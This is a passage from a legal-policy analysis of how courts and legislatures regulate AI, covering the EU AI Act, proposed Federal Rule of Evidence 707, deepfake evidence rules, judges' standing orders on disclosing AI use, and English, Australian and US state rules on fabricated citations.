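- **Normative:** the law applies but arguably fails to achieve its aim, because it covers too little or too much, or because the aim itself has changed.
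- **Institutional:** it is unclear who has the authority, knowledge and legitimacy to decide.

The next step is to choose openly between a permissive approach, which leaves the technology alone for now, and a precautionary one. A permissive approach leaves the people harmed by the technology to campaign for change, while a precautionary one leaves that to the people who profit from it. Lawmakers should make this choice before deciding whether to stretch existing law by analogy, write new law or rethink the whole system.

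Applied to fabricated citations, the method fairly clearly favours changing the sanctions or the procedure over writing a new definition of the misconduct. A new definition would add little because there has been almost no application uncertainty since *Mata*. Changes to sanctions or procedure would address the remaining uncertainty, which is mostly normative and concerns whether Rule 11 deters people and who pays for the checking. The opposing parties who bear that cost are scattered across thousands of unrelated cases and are unlikely to organise, so rule-makers have a reason not to wait for them to complain.

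### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a large test of whether neutral wording makes a law last. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, with a definition of AI meant to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use. It banned some uses, such as social scoring, and set requirements for others, such as those in education and law enforcement, without prescribing how developers should build the systems.

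Then ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a scheme based on uses did not cover it properly. Legislators added duties for companies that develop such models, including technical documentation and a summary of the training data. They added stricter duties, including testing and incident reporting, for models presumed to pose systemic risk because their training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

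France, Germany and Italy had objected that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They were right that the additions departed from neutrality, but without them the Act would have come into force in August 2024 without adequate rules for the most widely discussed AI systems in the world. The specific provisions made the law more durable, at least at first. The computing threshold could become obsolete, so the Act lets the Commission change it without new legislation. This keeps the figure current but gives elected legislators less control.

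Neutrality was also a convenient basis for complaints that would have reduced regulation if they had succeeded. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, complained that the Act violated the principle because its definition covered too many kinds of AI. DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, complained that the duties for general-purpose models violated it by singling out one kind.

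The Act needed a specific addition because its original categories did not fit the new models. Rule 11 does not have this problem because it covers signed court papers, including briefs drafted by AI.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 fits AI less well, because it is about witnesses. An expert may give an opinion only if the party calling her shows that, more likely than not, it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. If she used AI to reach her opinion, the judge examines that use under the same rule. But if a prosecutor offers a facial-recognition match through a technician who merely "pressed the button", the technician has no expert opinion to examine, and as Furman explains, Rule 702 does not clearly apply to the software's output.

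The evidence committee published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply when a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert. If a person giving the same evidence would have to satisfy Rule 702, the machine-generated evidence would have to satisfy it too. The committee was thus proposing a separate rule for machines in order to hold them to the standard for people. It had decided against changing Rule 702 itself, partly because it had amended that rule in 2023 and partly because a subdivision on machines seemed too specific for a general rule.

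The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the proposal as written, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony. Of the 59 written comments received by the February 2026 deadline, three supported it without qualification, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it.

Many of the objections concerned the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, called it "vast and vague" and observed that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence (WLF, 2026). The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", and the committee's note gave a mercury thermometer as an example. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, replied that a thermometer reading isn't machine-generated in the first place, and doubted that courts would apply the rule consistently (AAJ, 2026).

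Other critics objected to borrowing the standard for human experts. A submission in the hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that readers should not have to translate that standard's vocabulary into "the world of machines, models and algorithms". Under a separate standard, however, courts would apply different tests to the same AI result depending on whether an expert presented it.

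The Foundation also feared that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence (WLF, *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). Some critics thought the committee would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert by setting conditions for it. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead.

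Her wording describes what the software does, which is probably the better test. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave the committee the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of a phone. An exact copy may not need an expert. If someone then feeds the copy into an AI tool that infers how people are connected, that tool is doing an expert's work.

The parties' views on whether the problem existed matched their interests. The Justice Department, whose prosecutors offer this kind of evidence, said the problem had not yet arisen and that it preferred to have no Rule 707 at all. Owens, whose colleagues have to challenge such evidence, said they were already seeing it. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant.

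By May 2026 the committee had a redraft that it preferred:

| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" | "A product of artificial intelligence" |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Standard | Refers to Rule 702 | Writes out the same four requirements |
| Expert to establish reliability | Not expressly required | Ordinarily required, with exceptions |
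| Notice to the other side | Only in the committee's note | Required by the rule |

The redraft replaces one problem of definition with another. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this definition could cover a programmable thermostat. It comes from a federal statute, but the Justice Department told the committee it uses a different one.

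The redraft also shows why equal treatment may call for different requirements. Lawyers can cross-examine a human expert but not a program, so someone who can explain the program may be needed to make its output as open to challenge as the expert's testimony. Even then, the expert might only have to satisfy the judge before trial, and the jury could see the output with nobody to question. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which speaks for corporate defendants and their lawyers, raised this problem in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. It also asked for rules that would be workable for "litigants and companies".

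The redraft changed so much that it would have needed another round of public comment, which the committee declined to start on May 7. Members unanimously agreed to discuss it with AI specialists and practising lawyers in the autumn, and Furman's report left open whether any rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Officials have since been "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

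### Deepfakes and ordinary forgeries

At the same meeting, the committee debated Rule 901(c), its draft rule on deepfakes, which raises a question close to whether AI-assisted errors need their own standard. Under the draft, a party who thinks generative AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence to support that finding. The side offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual.

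James Dever, who chairs the judiciary's main rules committee, asked why the higher standard should apply only to AI fakes and not to all alleged forgeries. Another member, whom the minutes do not name, said courts had always dealt with forgeries that were hard to detect. Furman thought deepfakes differed because they are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to a jury. He wondered whether the rule should cover every kind of fake, which would remove the need to define generative AI. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, was wary of this because it would change settled law on other evidence, such as social media posts.

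Capra is right to worry about neutral wording. A general rule strong enough for deepfakes could make it harder to use ordinary photographs and messages that nobody had trouble with before. An AI-specific rule avoids that problem, but a video that a skilled editor had faked by hand would face a lower standard than an equally convincing AI fake. The Justice Department's Elizabeth Shapiro also asked how anyone could show that AI had made a fake if AI fakes are so hard to detect. Capra answered that the device an item came from, or the other files stored with it, might show this. The Sixth Circuit did not face this problem of proof in *Whiting*.

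Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had encountered a deepfake challenge. But the existing rules have already produced conflicting results. A New York appeals court excluded a video as an inadequately authenticated deepfake, while a federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as sufficient authentication despite a credible challenge. Capra said the draft would change both outcomes. The committee decided to keep refining the draft and hold it in reserve, to allow quick action if deepfakes became common.

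Canadian institutions are similarly split. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. The Canadian Judicial Council has instead advised judges to use existing tools, such as cross-examination and records of who handled an item. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) describes one of the Ontario decisions that the council discusses, *R. v. Medow*. The judge accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but needed no special rule to reject unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

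### Statutes against "the AI did it"

Utah and California have used AI-specific statutes more narrowly, to bar certain defenses that blame AI. Under a provision Utah enacted in 2024, a business accused of breaking certain consumer-protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with it. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

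Both statutes name AI, but their aim is technology-neutral. They put a person who used AI in the same position as if she had not used it. The Fifth Circuit similarly warned that "I used AI" will not excuse an offence.

Neither provision would do much about false citations. Utah's concerns the laws that its consumer-protection division enforces, and a legal brief is not normally a consumer transaction. California's applies to lawsuits for harm, so it could matter if a client sued a lawyer over a brief that lost the case, but not in a sanctions hearing. It also allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the lawyer could still argue that the client would have lost anyway or that the company that sold the software shares the blame. The lawyer could not argue that nobody is responsible because the AI acted by itself, but a court would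 probably have rejected that argument without the statute.

The fact that AI made an error can also be evidence of what someone knew. Utah's main consumer-sales law lists practices that count as deceptive only if the seller commits them "knowingly or intentionally". If a shop's chatbot invents a discount and nobody at the shop is aware of it, the AI's role is no defence in itself, but it may help to show that the shop did not know. The natural reading is that the state must still prove the shop's knowledge. ChatGPT's role was similarly relevant to Steven Schwartz's state of mind in *Mata*.

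The statutes give people certainty before anyone sues, but a lawyer may argue that a ban on blaming AI implies permission to blame other software. Legislators could avoid this by writing that no tool's independent operation is a defence, although they would then have to consider how the rule applies to lifts, brakes and pacemakers.

### Precise rules that do not name AI

Whether a rule names AI does not determine how precise it is, although people often assume that technology-neutral rules must be vague.

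| | Names no technology | Names AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | Read every authority before you cite it | Tick a box to say whether generative AI drafted any of the text |
| **Open-ended** | Make an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" | Show that the AI's output came from reliable methods |

The duty to read every authority gives a lawyer as much certainty as most AI rules could, and it will still make sense when today's chatbots are gone. It also avoids the need to define AI, which caused so much trouble with Rule 707. A rule that names the technology is more useful when the existing rule depends on something AI lacks, such as a human witness, or when a stricter general rule would burden people who cause no problem.

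Whether a precise rule is worth writing also depends on how often it will apply. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), explained that precise rules cost more to write, while open-ended standards cost more to apply, because people must work out what they mean each time. With an allowance for obsolescence, a simple version of the comparison is that a precise rule pays for itself if

$$n \times L \times s > F$$

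where *n* is the number of cases a year, *L* the number of years before the rule becomes obsolete, *s* the average saving per case after subtracting the cost of wrong results, and *F* the cost of making the rule. For deepfakes in federal court, *n* is still small. For fabricated citations it is large, but a new AI-specific definition of the misconduct would save little in each case because judges already know that an invented authority is forbidden.

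Advice about particular tools can go somewhere easier to change, as Koops suggested. When the evidence committee failed to get a rule on letting jurors question witnesses, it sent its draft safeguards to the Federal Judicial Center, which put them in its handbook for trial judges. The center could also add advice on chatbots to the handbook and revise it when the software changes.

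## Orders to disclose or certify the use of AI

A federal judge can issue a standing order on chatbots for her own cases at once, without waiting for a committee, and can withdraw it just as easily. Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first one on generative AI on May 30, 2023, three days after The New York Times reported on the fake cases in *Mata*. There were 23 such orders by February 2024, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, and 28 by June, according to its *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. Even then, only about 2 percent of the more than 1,600 federal trial and magistrate judges had issued one.

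### From a reminder to a ban

The mildest orders add no new duty. In December 2023 Judge Iain Johnston of the Northern District of Illinois added AI to the procedures for his cases (eDiscovery Today, *AI Certification*, 2023). His order requires anyone who uses AI for a filing to comply with Rule 11(b), Rule 26(g) (the equivalent for discovery papers), and any other relevant rule (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). It cites Grossman, Grimm and Brown's *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), which argues against requiring more.

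Starr demands more, requiring everyone who appears before him, including people who never use a chatbot, to file a certificate at the start of the case. It must state either that generative AI will not draft any part of any filing, or that a human will check AI-drafted language against "print reporters or traditional legal databases". If a party doesn't file the certificate, Starr strikes its papers.

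His whole court later adopted a disclosure rule. Its local rules of September 2024 require a party that uses generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose this on the first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". The judge can then direct the party to identify the passages prepared with AI.

Other judges want that detail from the outset. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade, whose 2023 order also covers confidentiality, requires filers to name the program and identify the text it helped to draft. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, has required similar information since May 2025, and a certificate that someone has checked all the citations. The certificate covers the whole paper, so a lawyer who uses AI for one paragraph must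 also certify the citations she found herself.

In one of the strictest orders, Judge Newman of the Southern District of Ohio bans the use of AI to prepare filings. According to Michelle Yeary's April 2026 survey of these orders for the Drug and Device Law blog, he makes exceptions for information from legal search engines, internet search engines and Microsoft's office software.

Suppose a lawyer writes a brief herself, has ChatGPT redraft two paragraphs, and then checks every citation. The brief contains no errors.

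| Order | What the lawyer must do because of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Johnston | Nothing beyond the existing rules |
| Starr | Certify at the start of the case that a human will check AI-drafted language |
| Northern District of Texas local rule | Disclose the use on the first page, and identify the two paragraphs if the judge asks |
| Vaden | Name ChatGPT, identify the paragraphs and certify that no confidential business information reached anyone unauthorised |
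| Arteaga | Name ChatGPT, identify the paragraphs, explain how she used it and certify that every citation is accurate |
| Newman | Not use it |

None of these orders would require her to mention that a colleague had redrafted the same paragraphs. Under the last four, a court could find her in breach even if her brief is entirely accurate. Newman's list of possible sanctions includes contempt and dismissal of the lawsuit. These orders therefore regulate AI assistance even when it produces no error.

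### Which orders have lasted

Yeary's survey still included the Texas local rule and Newman's ban, as well as a similar ban by another Ohio judge. It also included an order of the Western District of North Carolina requiring every filing to include a certificate that nobody used AI to research it, except AI built into traditional legal research tools. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, Starr's colleague in the same court, and Judge Olvera in southern Texas have adopted nearly the same certificate as Starr's. Yeary does not claim that her list is complete, so an order's absence doesn't mean that the judge has withdrawn it.

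In June 2023, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes ordered anyone who used generative AI for research or drafting to disclose the tool and how they used it. He withdrew the order almost a year later because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, as he told an American Bar Association meeting, according to Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order*. He gave up very little by withdrawing it, because the order's presumption that filers, as "living, breathing, thinking human beings", have read all the authorities they cite came from Rule 11, which still applies.

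Yeary reports that Judge Coleman, who sits in the same district as Fuentes and Johnston, prohibits the use of AI to draft memoranda. A lawyer with one case before Johnston and another before Coleman must therefore work differently in each. Other courts have avoided this problem by issuing no orders on AI. In June 2026 the Eastern District of Virginia had no AI standing orders, and Judge Leonie Brinkema had confirmed that its Alexandria division would not issue any, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*.

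### What judges hope to gain

Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of northern California wrote one of the most detailed orders. It requires filers to identify the tools they used to draft text, to keep a record of the passages and prompts, and to identify any AI-generated evidence. He told Law360 that lawyers kept trying to avoid sanctions by arguing that they hadn't known AI could invent cases, and that he saw his order as a way to educate both lawyers and people without lawyers.

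That was a good reason in 2023, but a court can warn people without requiring disclosure. Johnston could warn readers just as well by adding a sentence about hallucinations to his reminder. A form that people must sign may get more attention than a notice on a website, but only those who know about the order will sign it.

Judge Gene Pratter of Pennsylvania compared her AI order to one she already used for self-represented litigants, who had to disclose any help from a lawyer who was not appearing in the case. Some courts, then, already require people to disclose human assistance. Grossman, Grimm and Brown oppose disclosure orders for lawyers, but they accept one for self-represented litigants for the same reason. If a court requires a litigant to disclose that a lawyer ghostwrote her filing, it treats AI no worse by requiring her to disclose that a chatbot did. Lawyers, however, do not normally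 have to name the associates and paralegals who helped with a brief.

Disclosure could also tell judges and opponents which briefs to check first. Yeary, who writes for defence lawyers, recommends reading an opponent's certifications carefully because they offer "a roadmap" for challenging the filing. But this works only if the people most likely to make mistakes also disclose. An example with invented figures shows what happens if they don't:

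| 1,000 invented briefs | Number | Share with a false citation | Share that disclose AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful AI users | 400 | 2% | 90% |
| Careless AI users | 100 | 40% | 20% |
| People who did not use AI | 500 | 1% | None |

In this example, about 15 of the 380 briefs with a disclosure contain a false citation (4 percent), compared with about 38 of the 620 briefs without a disclosure (roughly 6 percent). A clerk who checked only the disclosed briefs would be checking the group with the lower rate of false citations. If every AI user disclosed, the rates would be 9.6 percent with a disclosure and 1 percent without, and the clerk could rely on disclosure to choose which briefs to check.

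Real figures would differ, but careless users might well disclose less often. A lawyer who doesn't read the cases she cites may not read the judge's standing orders either. Others don't know that they have anything to disclose. This may have happened to Ravinder Dhillon, the English prosecutor whose false precedent apparently came from an AI answer on a search page. Heather Hersh did not mention AI in her first answer to a show-cause order, so a box on a form probably would not have led her to disclose it.

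### The objections

Grossman, the Waterloo professor who had urged the Fifth Circuit to drop the reference to AI from its proposed certificate, wrote her article with Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Daniel Brown, a computer scientist. They argue first that the orders are redundant because Rule 11, Rule 26(g) and lawyers' professional rules already impose the same duties. If those rules do not deter someone, they find it hard to imagine what a judge's own order would add.

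They were right about the duties, but they thought the existing rules deterred misuse adequately, and Grossman told Law360 in early 2024 that she expected fake citations to go away as lawyers learned AI's limitations. The more than 2,000 decisions on Charlotin's list show that this was too optimistic. However, the failure of the existing rules is not evidence that disclosure orders work. Testing that would require comparing the rate of false citations in similar courts with and without an order, before and after it took effect.

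The second objection is that it is unclear exactly what the orders cover. In 2023 Grossman, Grimm and Brown asked whether a lawyer who edits with Grammarly, a writing assistant, would have to disclose it, and predicted that AI would soon be part of most search engines and word processors. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) finds that many orders confuse AI with generative AI. Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to sort search results for decades, so a lawyer may breach an order that covers any "use of AI" without knowing that she used it.

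The exceptions in these orders also cause problems. Newman allows information from internet search engines, which now show AI-written summaries above their results. He also allows Microsoft's office software, which includes an AI assistant, so a lawyer who reads the exceptions broadly could use that assistant even where ChatGPT is forbidden. The exception in western North Carolina would probably have covered Lexis+ AI, which gave the lawyer in *Flowz Digital* a non-existent case. But that order also requires a lawyer or paralegal to check every statement and citation, which would have caught the error.

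The third is that lawyers and litigants will avoid useful tools. Kang and another California judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, advise filers to keep all their prompts. Grossman expects many lawyers to respond with "Just don't use it". Martínez-Olguín also requires the lead trial lawyer to personally verify AI-generated content, although in large cases that lawyer seldom checks the citations in every motion. A ban can take away the only help that people without a lawyer can afford. Daniel Linna, who teaches law and technology at Northwestern University, suggested that courts use the research tools they already have to check those people's citations.

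Disclosing prompts could also reveal a lawyer's strategy. American law generally protects a lawyer's work product, the material she prepares for a case, from the other side, and a series of prompts such as "find the weakest point in our causation argument" would show how she plans to argue. Kang's order mostly avoids this problem because it requires her to keep the records and not to file them. Orders that require her to explain how she used the tool are more likely to expose protected material, though an explanation such as "to shorten two paragraphs" would not.

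Grossman, Grimm and Brown prefer a public notice or, if a court insists on a rule, one local rule for all its judges, adopted after public comment. Grimm reasoned that a lawyer who must follow a different order for each judge will eventually get one wrong. A local rule does not automatically solve this problem. In the Northern District of Texas, Kacsmaryk's own certificate requirement was still on Yeary's list more than a year after the local rule, so a lawyer who uses AI in a case before him has to file the certificate and also disclose the use on the brief.

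Courts could remove much of the burden by asking about AI only when they have a reason to. Under Singapore's guidance, court users don't have to declare AI use in advance, but the court may ask them to confirm that they followed the guidance. American judges can already do much the same with a show-cause order, as the appeals courts did in *Fletcher* and *Whiting*.

### A second offence in *Bunce*

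*Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations* shows how much a standing order adds when someone breaks it. Judge Kai Scott, of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, had already fined a lawyer named Rajan $2,500 for citing made-up cases. She had also issued a standing order on AI in March 2025. When the plaintiff later asked for travel costs after a cancelled deposition, Rajan objected and asked for sanctions himself. His motion had several erroneous citations, at least one of them to a case that didn't exist.

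On March 11, 2026, Scott ordered Rajan to explain why the citations did not violate Rule 11 or her standing order. He replied that the opposing lawyer had refused to discuss the costs with him, that his deadline was close and that he did not normally practise in court. He also argued that the standing order did not clearly require "human verification only". The Volokh Conspiracy notes that he claimed to have checked the citations with an AI-assisted research tool.

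Scott was unpersuaded. She applied the objective test, whether Rajan should have known that the citations were wrong, and found that he should have. He could have requested more time, and she would have granted it. Rajan proposed a penalty of $950 because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions. In April Scott fined him $5,000 and warned that a third violation would lead to a referral to the state's disciplinary board.

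She set the amount by comparing it with his "previous Rule 11 violation", and Rule 11 alone would have supported it. The standing order could show that Rajan had notice of the risk, but his earlier fine showed that more clearly. Rule 11 required him to make a reasonable inquiry, and a check that misses a non-existent case is hard to defend as reasonable. With the order, he could also argue about what kind of checking its wording required. Starr's wording would have prevented this, since it specifies that a human being must do the checking, using traditional sources.

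A certificate could be more useful against a first offender. Steven Schwartz could tell himself in early 2023 that asking ChatGPT was legal research, but he could not honestly have signed a statement that he had looked up each case in a traditional database. If he had signed it without checking, he would have knowingly made a false statement, which would have been evidence of the bad faith that judges in the Second Circuit must find when they impose sanctions on their own initiative. Judge Cronan of the Southern District of New York goes furthest in this direction, as Yeary reports, by requiring people who use AI to describe in detail how they verified every authority and factual claim it generated.

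Starr's certificate is weaker evidence than one attached to a brief, because people sign it at the start of the case as a promise to check future filings. A lawyer who breaks that promise may have forgotten it, whereas a certificate attached to a brief describes what she has just done.

However, none of this depends on AI. A certificate that the signer has read every cited authority would expose the same lie from a lawyer who copied her citations from an old brief, and she could not avoid signing it by denying she had used a chatbot.

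### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

England and Wales have taken a different approach, which depends on the kind of document. A working group of the Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on the civil courts, published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, on February 17, 2026. The group, led by the senior judge Sir Colin Birss, proposed no new rule for statements of case, which set out each side's claims, or for skeleton arguments, the English counterpart of briefs. These documents would only have to name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them.

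The group's main reason was that lawyers already answer to their regulators for what they file. It also expected that people would soon find it hard to tell when and how a lawyer had used AI, and that declarations would lead to more questions for the court and more delay. It gave the example of Garfield Law, a firm whose regulator allowed it to use an AI platform to produce simple court documents on condition that designated solicitors remain accountable. The group was also wary of requiring lawyers to name the tool, because people might think responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software.

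The group proposed the opposite for trial witness statements. A lawyer who helped to prepare one would have to declare that nobody had used AI to write its content or to reword, strengthen or weaken the witness's account. The group would still allow automatic transcription. English rules require a statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes, a lawyer also may not shape the statement through leading questions or go beyond her notes of what the witness told her.

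Expert witnesses could use AI, but would have to name the tools and explain how they used them. The group cited a 2025 survey in which 20 percent of 525 experts had used AI in their work as expert witnesses.

People who responded to the consultation largely agreed about lawyers' documents but not about witness statements. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"* reports that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warned that the declaration would raise costs by causing "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about the declaration itself. In an update that the law firm Reed Smith dates to June 30, the consultation group acknowledged the concern that AI could change evidence in ways that are hard to notice. But Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that the group also said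 many of the concerns overlapped with existing principles and were not "novel issues created by AI".

The final report came out at the end of October with 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. It kept the basic division. Lawyers would have no general duty to declare AI use in statements of case or skeleton arguments, or to name their tools. Instead, the committee that writes the civil rules would issue a practice direction (official instructions that supplement the rules) setting out in one place the courts' existing approach to accuracy, responsibility and sanctions.

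The declaration for witness statements changed in two ways. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the witness would now make it, and the test would be whether an AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content". The group stressed that its concern was the result of using AI, not the use itself, so a witness could still use AI to correct her spelling. Statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves would be exempt unless the lawyer was giving evidence about the facts. Experts would have to declare AI that generated or influenced the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) adds that the group did not recommend requiring parties to ask permission before using AI.

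"Influenced" is a broad word. A witness who has talked through an accident with a chatbot before writing anything down may not know whether the conversation changed what she remembers, so she could sign the declaration honestly and be wrong. The interim wording, about who or what altered the text, was easier to apply but would have missed this kind of influence.

In November 2026, a British judge instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026).

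The proposals do not cover litigants without a lawyer, the people most likely to need help. These litigants were outside the group's remit, and no regulator supervises them. The interim report suggested that a declaration might alert the court to unreliable material, but noted that litigants could ignore it. The group also did not want to discourage a technology that helps people use the courts. The final report asks the council to urgently consider guidance for litigants without a lawyer. Birss has separately suggested a strict page limit for litigants' outlines of their case, which would help judges cope with long AI-drafted claims and would not need to mention AI.

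### New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, also separates argument from evidence, but is stricter about both. Its practice note SC Gen 23, which the interim report summarises, requires every affidavit or witness statement to state that AI was not used to generate its content. An author who uses AI for written submissions must verify in the document that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

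| | England and Wales (recommended) | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Written argument | A named lawyer takes responsibility, with no AI declaration | If the author used AI, she verifies the citations in the document |
| Witness's account | The witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance | The statement must say that AI did not generate the content |
| Expert report | The expert discloses AI that generated or influenced the substance | The practice note limits the use of AI |
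| Permission to use AI | Not required | Available in exceptional cases for annexes and exhibits to witness statements |

The two systems are most alike in how they treat the witness's account. For written argument, the New South Wales requirement has the advantage of specifying exactly what a lawyer must check, including relevance, because AI can cite a real case that is irrelevant. However, it applies only to people who used AI. A lawyer who copied five citations from a textbook without reading the cases has just as much need to check them, but she doesn't have to verify anything in her submissions.

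### Argument and evidence

There is a good reason to treat legal arguments and witness testimony differently. A judge can check a legal argument against outside sources. If a brief quotes *Cooter*, the judge can open *Cooter* and see whether the quotation is right, whoever wrote it. But a witness's memory is often the only source for what she saw. Suppose she tells a chatbot, "I think the van was moving," and it produces the sentence "The van was moving quickly." The new sentence might be true, but it no longer matches what she remembers, and nobody can discover that by looking something up. The court therefore needs to know where the words came from.

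That justifies a declaration about where the words came from, but not necessarily one about AI, because a solicitor can turn "I think" into a confident assertion just as easily. In the Business and Property Courts, lawyers must already certify how they prepared a trial statement. In other civil courts, the statement must still be in the witness's own words, but the lawyer makes no such declaration. If those courts adopted a declaration that covered only AI, a witness would have to disclose a chatbot's changes to her statement but not her solicitor's. The interim report considered extending the stricter regime to every civil court, but concluded that this was outside the group's terms of reference. The focus on AI therefore partly reflects what the group was asked to examine.

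AI adds one risk, because a witness can use it to rewrite her statement at home, without a lawyer who owes duties to the court, and may see this as only tidying up. But a chatbot can also leave a better record than a person. In a rape trial in Lewes, the only prosecution witness had used AI to prepare for cross-examination, and the witness's phone contained practice questions with suggested answers. The trial judge stopped the case. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, partly because the jury could see the AI material in full, whereas coaching by a person usually happens in private. The court still said that witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing with AI.

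A neutral declaration could cover both risks. The witness would state that the account is from her own memory and that no person or software suggested or strengthened its substance. The declaration would mention software only to make clear that a chatbot counts, and it would treat her solicitor and the chatbot alike.

A document's title also doesn't determine whether its contents are argument or evidence. Abid Hussain's 18 non-existent cases reached the English High Court partly through a witness statement, but they were legal research that anyone could have looked up. The final report's exemption for statements that lawyers sign themselves is sensible here, because Hussain's mistake was failing to read the cases, which a declaration about AI would not have corrected.

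Expert reports contain both kinds of material. The other side can check a cited article by searching for it, but to test the expert's opinion it needs to know how she reached it. If software did part of the reasoning, the opposing lawyer needs to know that to ask useful questions. English experts already have a similar duty when people help them. Practice Direction 35 requires an expert to say who carried out any test or experiment she relies on and whether she supervised it. Requiring her to disclose AI that shaped her opinion extends that duty to software.

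## Court rules and ethics guidance rewritten because of AI

Florida's local courts had issued varied orders on disclosing AI use and certifying filings, much as individual federal judges have. On May 28, 2026, the Florida Supreme Court replaced them with one clause that does not mention AI. Since June 15, anyone who signs a filing in Florida, including a litigant without a lawyer, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". In *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, the court explained that the risks of generative AI had prompted the change and that it wanted a uniform statewide rule.

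The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases, had taken the opposite approach in February, with a rule that applies only to generative AI. In June the Supreme Court of Texas proposed a rule that covers every filing, as Florida's does, but words the signer's duty differently.

### Florida, Texas and Oklahoma compared

The table compares Florida's new clause with the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) and the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026).

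| | Florida | Texas (proposed) | Oklahoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Every signed filing | Every signed filing | Any text that generative AI produced or modified |
| Duty | The authorities exist and are accurately cited | The signer has reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy, including that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | A person responsible for the document has verified the text as accurate |
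| "To the best of the signer's knowledge" | Not in this clause | Not in this clause | Not in the rule |
| Possible sanctions | Reprimand, contempt, striking the paper, dismissal, costs, legal fees and others | Much the same list, but the sanction must be proportionate | Waiver of the affected issue, striking the paper, contempt and others |
| Effective date | June 15, 2026 | Planned for October 1, 2026 | February 18, 2026 |

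The Texas court took comments until September 1 and warned that it might change the text in response. Its list of orders for the year (Supreme Court of Texas, 2026) shows the preliminary approval of June 26 but no final approval as of the latest entry, dated September 22. It is therefore unclear whether the rule took effect on October 1, or in what form.

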